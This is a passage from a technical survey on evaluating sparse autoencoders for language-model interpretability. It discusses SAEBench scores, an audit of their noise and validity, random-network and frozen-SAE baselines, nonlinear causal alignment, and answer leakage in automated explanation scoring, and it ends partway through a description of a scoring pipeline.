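SCR and TPP both treat an SAE as good if a small group of latents carries all of a concept and little else. They test this by setting latents to zero, which is more demanding than steering. Steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread across many, but erasing the concept requires finding every latent that carries it.

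RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact in the model without disturbing others. They encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copy the values of latents selected by a training procedure from Tokyo to Paris, and let the model continue. Ideally, the model now places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The cause score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two. RAVEL is a fair test only if the model stores a city's country and language separately enough for researchers to edit one alone. Karvonen and colleagues' supervised reference method reached 0.87, so a fairly clean separation is possible.

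For the automated explanation score, GPT-4o-mini writes a description of each latent, then uses it to predict which of 14 new texts activate the latent. Four of the texts activate it, and the other ten are chosen at random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. If none of the random texts activated the latent, always answering "no" would score 0.71, so the usable part of the scale is narrow. Using this score to measure quality assumes that a good latent is one whose activations can be predicted from a short description.

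### Better reconstruction without better scores

Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction does not reliably improve the other scores. At L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth out of seven. Yet in the usual range of L0, the large Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B did best on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, and were at or near the top on sparse probing. Other designs show the same mismatch, such as Gated SAEs, which scored better than p-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption.

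Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and explanation scores for every design, but made absorption worse and lowered SCR for most of them. Matryoshka was the main exception. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the scores into one number because any weighting would hide these trade-offs.

The scores may disagree because reconstruction misses qualities that the other scores detect, or because those other scores are unreliable. An early version of SAEBench shows that the other scores can be unreliable. It found unusually little absorption in basic SAEs with a sparsity penalty, but after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, these SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The team believes that the earlier SAEs had scored well because many of their latents never fired.

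### Five requirements for a proxy score

In May 2026, Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, published an audit of these scores. It lists five properties that a good proxy score should have:

1. It rises with an SAE's true quality wherever researchers can measure true quality.
2. It rises as an SAE trains.
3. It stays nearly the same when someone scores the same SAE again with a different random seed.
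4. It separates different SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations.
5. It ranks SAEs in the same order when someone changes a setting that should not matter, such as the number of latents removed.

No single experiment can check all five, so Chanin ran three. They covered sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and explanation scores, but not the absorption score, which diagnoses one fault, or a score for removing knowledge from chat models.

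### Scoring the same SAE five times

The first experiment used a published SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin ran every evaluation on it five times with different random seeds, which affect, for example, which latents are chosen and how the probes are trained. Since the SAE never changed, any variation in its scores is noise.

| Score | Standard deviation | Mean | Deviation as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
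|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.001 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.019 | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.010 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
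| SCR, 10 latents | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

TPP is noisiest when researchers remove few latents. At 10 latents, the standard deviation was 39% of the mean, partly because the mean was only 0.025.

RAVEL's disentanglement score is stable even though the two components it averages, cause and isolation, vary much more. Its standard deviation is 0.001, but would be about 0.013 if the components varied independently. They must therefore move in opposite directions, probably because the procedure that selects latents sometimes settles on a stronger edit and sometimes on a more targeted one. A cause score reported alone may reflect which kind of edit the procedure happened to select.

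For explanation scores, much of the noise comes from the choice of latents. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002. This helps when researchers rescore one SAE, but not when they compare different SAEs, because latents with the same number in two SAEs don't correspond to each other.

### The smallest reliable difference

The last column of the table shows the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that noise is unlikely to explain. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the runs are independent, the difference between two scores has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$.

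If $\sigma$ were known exactly, the usual 95% threshold would be $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$. But Chanin had to estimate it from five runs. The estimate $s$ could easily be too low, so the threshold comes from the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\, s .$$

Suppose a new SAE scores 0.195 on SCR with 10 latents and the old one scores 0.174. The standard deviation is 0.008, so the threshold is $3.93 \times 0.008 \approx 0.031$. The improvement of 0.021, or 12%, is below this threshold, so two runs of the same SAE could plausibly differ that much.

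Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE, the audit's formula for the threshold is $t \times s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ has $2S - 2$ degrees of freedom. This gives about $2.27\,s$ for three runs and $1.46\,s$ for five. The audit reports lower values, $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which do not follow from its formula. With three runs each, the threshold in the SCR example is about 0.018, so an average improvement of 0.021 would exceed it.

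These thresholds are rough, because five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Chanin repeated the experiment on three other SAEs and says the standard deviations differ between SAEs by up to a factor of two, but some differed far more. For TPP with 20 latents, the standard deviation ranged from 0.001 on GPT-2 Small to 0.021 on a smaller SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

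To compare two designs rather than two finished SAEs, a team also has to account for variation between training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for SAEs trained from five different seeds. In one group, accuracy on the 113 probing tasks with one latent had a standard deviation of 0.004, about four times the noise Chanin found by rescoring a single SAE. This raises the threshold for comparing designs with one training run each from 0.004 to about 0.016. For RAVEL's disentanglement score, the standard deviation was 0.009, compared with 0.001 from rescoring. The ratios are only approximate because the two studies used different SAEs, but they suggest that even the scores that vary least on rescoring can give false confidence about a design.

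Some recent work still treats tiny differences as improvements. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) compares ways of pruning a language model, or deleting weights to reduce the compute it needs, by checking how well existing SAEs work afterwards. On Gemma-2-2B, two pruning methods have TPP scores of 0.0330 and 0.0325 with 10 latents, and the table highlights the first as better. Each score is an average over 26 layers, which reduces the noise. If the noise is independent between layers, the threshold for taking a difference seriously falls from about 0.039 to 0.008, which is still about 15 times the gap between the two methods. A cruder method in the same table scores 0.0131, a difference large enough to take seriously.

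### Scores during training

In the second experiment, Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. The first group had four clearly different SAEs: BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with 50 or 100 active latents. Chanin trained them on 1.5 billion tokens.

Sparse probing, sae-probes, explanation scores and RAVEL's disentanglement score all rose during training. TPP rose for all four SAEs with 10 or fewer latents removed and fell for all four with 50 or more removed. SCR fell for all four SAEs with 500 latents removed and for both BatchTopK SAEs with 10 removed. The steeper of those two BatchTopK declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens in the calculation, which is three times the smallest reliable difference.

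Chanin writes that these declines imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but the experiment does not quite show this because the analysis excludes the scores from before training. In another part of the audit, an SAE with random weights scored almost exactly zero on both SCR and TPP with 10 latents, far below the trained SAE on SCR, so at that setting training helps at first and any decline comes later.

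Chanin measured how well each score separates SAEs by dividing the spread between the four SAEs by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement and 1.8 for explanation scores. SCR with 20 latents or fewer had ratios of 3.5 to 3.9, better than some of the scores the audit recommends.

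Researchers usually compare much more similar SAEs, so the second group contained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested parts of the dictionary, from one to four, the training procedure sampled at each step. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and split the variation in every score into shares due to the variant, the seed, and fluctuations between checkpoints. If the scores were pure noise, the variants' share would exceed 20% in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

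Only 7 of the 34 scores passed that mark. Four were basic statistics: three measures of reconstruction and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. For SCR with 10 latents, the variant accounted for 9% of the variation, and seeds and checkpoints accounted for the rest.

Agreement between scores was also lower for similar SAEs. In the first group, the average rank correlation between two scores was 0.44 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). In the second it was 0.08, and sparse probing with one latent tended to rank the SAEs in the opposite order from sparse probing with ten latents. On nine scores, a different variant won for each of the three seeds, but Chanin points out that random choices among four variants would produce this result about 38% of the time.

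A score that fails to separate four SAEs may be right, because the SAEs may be equally good. The reconstruction measures ranked the variants in the same order for all three seeds, so the variants differ, but not necessarily in how well they capture the model's features. One variant scored highest on sae-probes with five latents every time, but it was not the one with the best reconstruction. The experiment therefore shows that most scores cannot guide small design choices, but cannot show that they failed to detect a real difference in quality.

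### Checking the scores against known features

The third experiment used SynthSAEBench's known features to check whether scores track true quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark's activations, with five designs at seven levels of L0. Chanin again measured true quality with MCC for the latents' directions and F1 for when they fire.

Each proxy score needed a synthetic version. For sparse probing, the task is to tell whether a particular feature or combination of features is active. The combinations imitate human concepts that cover several features, as "the letter L" might cover a capital and a lowercase feature. For TPP, groups of four sibling features stand in for professions, and for SCR, pairs of features from different trees stand in for profession and gender. RAVEL and explanation scores could not be tested this way, because RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change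 and explanation scores need text to describe.

The rank correlations with true quality were:

| Score | With MCC | With F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
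| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing was the most reliable score, but its values clustered near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP with 10 latents had no relationship to MCC, and SCR with 500 latents tended to give better SAEs lower scores.

Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with latents that match the 4,096 most frequent features exactly. SCR with 10 latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so removing ten also deletes several unrelated ones. A team that kept improving its SCR score could end up with an SAE that matches the true features less well.

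Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1. This rule is generous because, as L0 rises, MCC tends to rise or level off while F1 usually falls. The 35 SAEs cover a wide range of L0, so a score that increases with L0 could correlate with MCC without measuring quality. Comparing SAEs with the same L0 would rule this out, but with only five designs at each level, the correlations would be very imprecise.

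The results also depend on the settings of the synthetic data. On three altered versions of SynthSAEBench, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 down to −0.10, which Chanin takes as further evidence against SCR. But each altered version had only five trained SAEs, and with five items, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90. TPP with 10 latents did much better on the altered versions, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.77, compared with 0.18 on the original. All four TPP correlations include a perfect SAE and three deliberately broken ones, which should be easy to rank. Even so, TPP's failure may be partly specific to one synthetic dataset.

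### Scores that ignore the decoder

One of the audit's checks shows that several scores examine only an SAE's encoder and ignore the directions in its decoder. Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that every latent fired as before but had another latent's direction:

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
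| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The first three scores use only the latents' values, so they do not change when the directions are wrong. A researcher who steered the model with this SAE would push it in directions unrelated to the descriptions.

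This complicates the advice in Chanin's audit, which is to avoid SCR and TPP and report the reconstruction measures, sae-probes, sparse probing, RAVEL disentanglement and explanation scores. Reconstruction measures would expose a shuffled decoder, but they do not test whether a latent's direction represents the concept in its description. Of the recommended scores, only RAVEL tests that, and SAEBench's version works only on Gemma models. Following the advice on other models would leave no direct check on what the latents' directions mean.

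### Whether more training makes a better SAE

The second of the five requirements assumes that SAEs improve as they train. Training improves the reconstruction and sparsity that SAEs optimise, but it may not improve their features. Feature absorption is a counterexample, since Chanin and colleagues had already proved that it can lower the training loss. An SAE might therefore absorb more features as training continues and become worse at isolating concepts, in which case SCR should fall.

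The synthetic experiment helps show whether a score fell because it is a bad measure or because the SAEs got worse. SCR with 500 latents fell during training and was negatively correlated with true quality, so it is probably a bad measure. SCR with 10 latents fell for the BatchTopK SAEs but correlated at 0.65 with MCC on the original synthetic data, so the fall might reflect a real loss of quality. The evidence is also mixed for TPP with 500 latents, which fell during training but had a correlation of 0.60 with MCC and −0.49 with F1.

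Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of data. More data brought the latents steadily closer to those of the reference run, but SCR, RAVEL, absorption and explanation scores fluctuated, and TPP hardly changed. For one basic SAE with an unusually high L0, RAVEL disentanglement was 0.657 with 5 million tokens and 0.641 with 500 million. So although RAVEL and explanation scores rose during training in the audit, they do not always rise with more data.

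Explanation scores also depended on which activations the SAE was given. Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were far apart instead of choosing them at random. This raised explanation scores in 79% of matched comparisons but usually made reconstruction worse. The selected activations were unusually large and atypical of the model, so the higher scores do not necessarily mean a better account of what the model normally does.

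A falling score is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to reject the score. The evidence would be stronger if researchers also examined the features at several points in training, for example by checking whether absorption increases while SCR falls.

### From synthetic data to language models

The audit's third experiment assumes that a score's performance on synthetic activations carries over to real ones. This assumption is safer for failures than for successes. SCR with 500 latents fails even when every feature is a direction and every label is exact, so it is unlikely to work in messier conditions.

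Sparse probing's success on synthetic data is harder to transfer to language models. The synthetic labels come directly from the features that generated the activations, whereas the labels used on a language model are human concepts such as "is a dentist", which may not match the model's features. A probe can also succeed when the SAE has no latent dedicated to the feature. When features fired more often in the synthetic data, sparse probing scores for features outside the most frequent 4,096 began to correlate with MCC too, at around 0.7, even though the SAEs were not expected to have latents for them. Chanin explains that the probe can detect such features through other latents that tend to fire with them.

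Karvonen and colleagues found a clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on SCR with Gemma-2-2B, but not with Pythia-160M. They suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. If so, the SCR score partly measures the language model.

### SAEBench's ranking after the audit

The audit weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the scores on which they did best. But Karvonen and colleagues based their main SCR and TPP results on 20 latents, and had already noted that the patterns break down at 500, which is too many to reasonably inspect by hand. At 20 latents, SCR still correlated positively with MCC on the synthetic data, and its noise was only about 3%. The gaps between Matryoshka and other designs on SCR and absorption were around 30 to 40%, far too large for rescoring noise to explain. TPP is weaker support, because its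 noise at 20 latents was 36% of the mean on the SAE that Chanin tested most closely.

Matryoshka also scores better on RAVEL and absorption, neither of which depends on SCR or TPP. The evidence for Matryoshka on Gemma-2-2B is therefore reasonably good, at least for separating known concepts, but the evidence for most smaller improvements is much weaker. If a new penalty or activation function raises the sparse probing score by 0.01 in a single run, that gain is well within the noise, and researchers would need several training runs of each version to tell whether the change helped.

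## Comparison with random networks and random features

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be if there were nothing learned to find. To find out, researchers compute a random baseline: they replace some learned part of the setup with random values, run the same method and calculate the same score. If the new score is about as high, the original score is not evidence of the structure they removed.

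Suppose a probe predicts the sentiment of a text with 85% accuracy from a trained network's activations, and with 80% accuracy from the activations of the same network with random weights. Guessing gives 50%, so training the network accounts for only 5 of the probe's 35 points above chance.

The question that a baseline answers depends on what researchers randomise:

| Randomised part | What stays the same | What an equally high score shows |
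|---|---|---|
| All of the network's weights | The architecture and the text | The score does not need a trained network |
| All weights except the token embeddings | Also the learned vector for each token | The score needs no learning beyond those vectors |
| The SAE's decoder | The trained network and a learned encoder | The score does not need learned directions |
| The SAE's encoder | The trained network and a learned decoder | The score does not need learned firing patterns |

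### Saliency maps and a dead salmon

An influential early use of this check tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to image classifiers. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifiers' learned weights with random ones. Some methods still produced plausible maps, which could not have shown what the classifiers had learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

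A correction for multiple tests gets rid of the salmon's apparent brain activity, but it would not get rid of many of the false findings in interpretability. Random networks contain real information about their inputs, because a random layer scrambles a text without erasing it, and a probe can learn to read the scrambled version. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends testing a result against the same method's results on $B$ random networks:

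$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1} .$$

$T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ is the score on random network $b$. If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is $4/101 \approx 0.04$. With only 20 random networks, the lowest possible $\hat{p}$ is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. A word's identity often reveals its part of speech, so probes do well even on a random network if it preserves that identity.

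BERT may still have learned something about sentiment that the probes were too weak to detect, since each probe had 1,000 sentences and used an average over all the tokens in each one. The trained model's advantage also grew towards the later layers.

### SAEs on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of comparison on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

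- the ordinary trained model;
- a model whose weight matrices contain random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

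A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, and used each explanation to judge whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions' reconstruction scores were also much closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

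The result does not hold for every model. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in explanation scores between trained and random networks for their smallest models. Earlier studies had found clear differences between the two for a one-layer language model and for chess-playing models.

Random networks may do well because they pass on structure already in the text. Suppose the input vectors are sums of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse. A random linear layer with matrix $W$ outputs $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse coefficients. An SAE can look for $z$ in either $x$ or $Wx$. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks with a ReLU made even Gaussian noise easier to reconstruct from a few latents. They leave open which of these effects matters more in language models.

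On this account, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly. One latent from an untrained Pythia model fires on the word "trainers", and that word is recoverable from the activations. It would be a mistake to treat the latent's good explanation score as evidence of something the network learned.

One measure did separate trained from random models: how many different tokens a latent responds to. Heap and colleagues took the examples that activate a latent most and calculated the entropy

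$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $i$. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it stayed low.

The noise control also had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not indicate quality. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and also had good explanations. An average over 100 latents hides this difference, because a latent for a single word can score as well as one for an abstract concept.

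### Freezing parts of an SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
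- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, so training can change only each latent's threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.

Their headline comparison, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, combines two of these baselines. The soft-frozen decoder has an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for the ordinary SAE, an explanation score of 0.87 against 0.90, and a causal editing score (RAVEL disentanglement) of 0.73 against 0.72. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the ordinary SAE.

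No single baseline did this well on everything. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the averages over three training runs were:

| Score | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
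| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Choosing the best baseline separately for each score makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is. The frozen decoder's probing score also benefited somewhat from real data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. With uniformly random directions, the probing score was 0.67 and explained variance fell to 0.43.

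Across two SAE designs and three layers (two in Gemma-2-2B and one in Llama-3-8B), the ordinary SAE was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The claim that the baselines match ordinary SAEs is therefore too strong. With only three runs of each, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

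But the gaps are small. On sparse probing with one latent, an ordinary SAE beat one with random directions by 0.03, about the same as the ordinary SAE's standard deviation between runs. If learning the directions changes the score so little, an improvement of 0.03 from a new penalty is very weak evidence that the directions got better.

### Causal editing scores near 0.5

The causal editing results for the other two layers are less informative than they seem, because all the SAEs there, ordinary or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for leaving other facts alone.

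One of the baselines on Llama-3-8B scored 0.485 on causal editing, although its training had evidently failed, since its explained variance was zero and its probing accuracy was exactly at chance. The ordinary SAE of the same design scored 0.527, so a score in this range is little evidence that an SAE works. The baselines come close to ordinary SAEs on these layers mainly because the ordinary SAEs hardly work for this task either.

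Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is the useful case, where the score dropped from 0.72 to 0.55 when the decoder was frozen at random directions. This agrees with Chanin's finding that shuffling an SAE's decoder sharply lowers the same score.

### Which baseline tests which score

Explanation scores and sparse probing do not use the decoder, so freezing it affects them only by changing how the encoder trains, and the encoder can still learn useful firing patterns. The soft-frozen decoder's explanation score of 0.87 therefore shows that a latent can be easy to explain without a freely learned direction, but not that latents with random firing patterns are easy to explain.

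The frozen encoder tests that directly, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. So explanation scores can distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, at least for this model and this kind of randomness.

Sparse probing is less sensitive, since the frozen encoder still reached 0.64 with one latent, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Since the test picks the best latent, a large enough random dictionary can score well.

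### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds like very little movement, but it leaves considerable room for learning. Let $w_0$ be a latent's random starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The vector

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

also has length 1, because $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. It satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a given random start, so a latent can get about this close to almost any feature. The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random.

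Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table combines those results with the fully frozen decoder, using uniformly random starting directions throughout:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
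| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Scores for explained variance and causal editing both fall as the directions are constrained more tightly, with the largest drop at the last step. Even a small learned component seems to improve both scores a lot. Sparse probing scores show no such pattern, as expected, because sparse probing does not use the decoder.

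Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline by calculating that the probability of an arbitrary feature's direction lying within the range of any of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$. This makes an exact match practically impossible, but partial matches are still possible and can add up. If four latents with perpendicular initial directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the same feature and activate equally, their sum has a cosine similarity of $2.4/\sqrt{5.76 + 2.56} \approx 0.83$ with it. An SAE with 160 latents active at a time could represent features this way, but the experiment does not show whether it does.

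The baseline is also meant to test whether ordinary SAEs work mostly by making small adjustments to random directions. Korznikov and colleagues observed that after 5% of training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, though most of its directions had hardly moved. If directions stayed that close to their starting points throughout training, ordinary SAEs would be nearly as random as the baseline.

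The agreement between separately trained SAEs suggests that many latents move further from their starting directions. If two latents start perpendicular and each reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the same feature, their similarity to each other is only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% to 42% of latents matched a latent in another run with a similarity of at least 0.7. They studied different models and SAEs, so their result may not hold for Gemma-2-2B.

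### Equal scores and unequal SAEs

When a random baseline does as well as an ordinary SAE, either the SAE learned nothing useful or the score does not detect what it learned. The results on random language models include a clear example of the second case, since entropy showed a difference that the average explanation scores missed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict against SAEs.

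Beating a random baseline does not prove that an SAE is right either. Dictionary B in the earlier animal example would easily beat a random dictionary on reconstruction, despite its misleading "animal" latent. Random baselines only identify scores that can be reached without learning, so they miss systematic errors that the SAE learns, such as feature absorption.

### Causal methods on random networks

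Methods that intervene on the network are not necessarily safer, because a flexible enough method can supply the mechanism for the task that a random network lacks. Distributed alignment search, the best method overall for locating variables in MIB, trains directly on the kind of swap that researchers later use to score it.

Researchers start with an algorithm that contains a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. They choose an invertible map $\phi$ that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, and set aside some of those coordinates, $S$, for the variable. To swap the variable between two inputs, they rewrite both activations, copy the coordinates in $S$ from the source to the base, and convert the result back:

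$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big) .$$

Training adjusts only $\phi$, not the network's weights, so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible. In the standard version, $\phi$ is linear and amounts to a rotation, so the variable corresponds to a set of directions. The restriction to linear maps comes from the linear representation hypothesis and is not part of the general definition of a network implementing an algorithm.

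Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction, the test becomes empty. If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof relies on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
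3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The argument is roughly that each input leaves a distinct activation, so $\phi$ can identify the input and write the variable's correct value into the coordinates set aside for it. A swap then produces a new combination of coordinates. The inverse map can send that combination to any activation not already assigned to another combination, including one that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map therefore performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

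The fifth assumption excludes random networks because they do not solve the task, so the evidence about them is experimental. Sutter and colleagues used the name-completion task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, for whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear $\phi$, the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in randomly initialised models of every size. The fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task, scored lower than their random versions.

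Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their accuracy followed the model's progress fairly closely and came near 100% only at the end of training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task.

A nonlinear map can find variables that a linear map would miss because the network stores them nonlinearly, but it can also find variables that do not exist, a risk that a linear map limits. The same risk applies to the nonlinear functions that did well in the 2025 competition on MIB. Fitting them to a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of their gain depends on training.

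### New cases as a test

One reply is that structure found in a random network should not carry over to new cases. The name-completion experiments give this some support. Sutter and colleagues scored every map on sentences held out from training, and the nonlinear maps still reached 100% on random models. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The problem appeared only with new names, like those in MIB's hidden test set, because the ordinary held-out sentences were too similar to the training data.

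This check has limits. The theorem covers all possible inputs, so a map that works on every new case exists even for an algorithm the network does not use. The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a map from limited data, and a better-designed map or more varied examples might make finding one easier. Researchers also have to decide which kinds of new cases matter, since a map that fails on new names might pass on new sentence patterns. If they train on every case they care about, they have none left for testing.

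A failure on new cases is also ambiguous, because the map may have had too few examples to learn the variable properly even if the variable is real. Running the same test on a random copy of the network helps with this. If the map works on new names in the trained network but not in the random one, that is much better evidence of a learned mechanism than a high score on the trained network alone.

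## Test items that reveal the answer in automated explanation scoring

In automated explanation scoring, a language model called the scorer uses an explanation of a latent to predict where the latent fires. Random baselines change the network or the SAE, but researchers can also remove the explanation. If a simple rule gets the same test items right without it, a high score on those items is weak evidence that the explanation is accurate. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that three of four public scoring pipelines contained cues such a rule could use.

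### One scoring pipeline, step by step

Most of the evidence comes from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with explanations and scores. It uses fuzzing, a method that the research group EleutherAI described in 2024, in which the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For a latent in GPT-2 Small, a typical run works like this:

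1. Choose 20 texts in which the latent fires. These are the positives.
2. Crop each text to 17 tokens, centred on the token where the latent fires most strongly.
3. Mark every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text.
4. Add five negatives, which are texts in which the latent does not fire. Mark $n$ randomly chosen tokens in each, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up.
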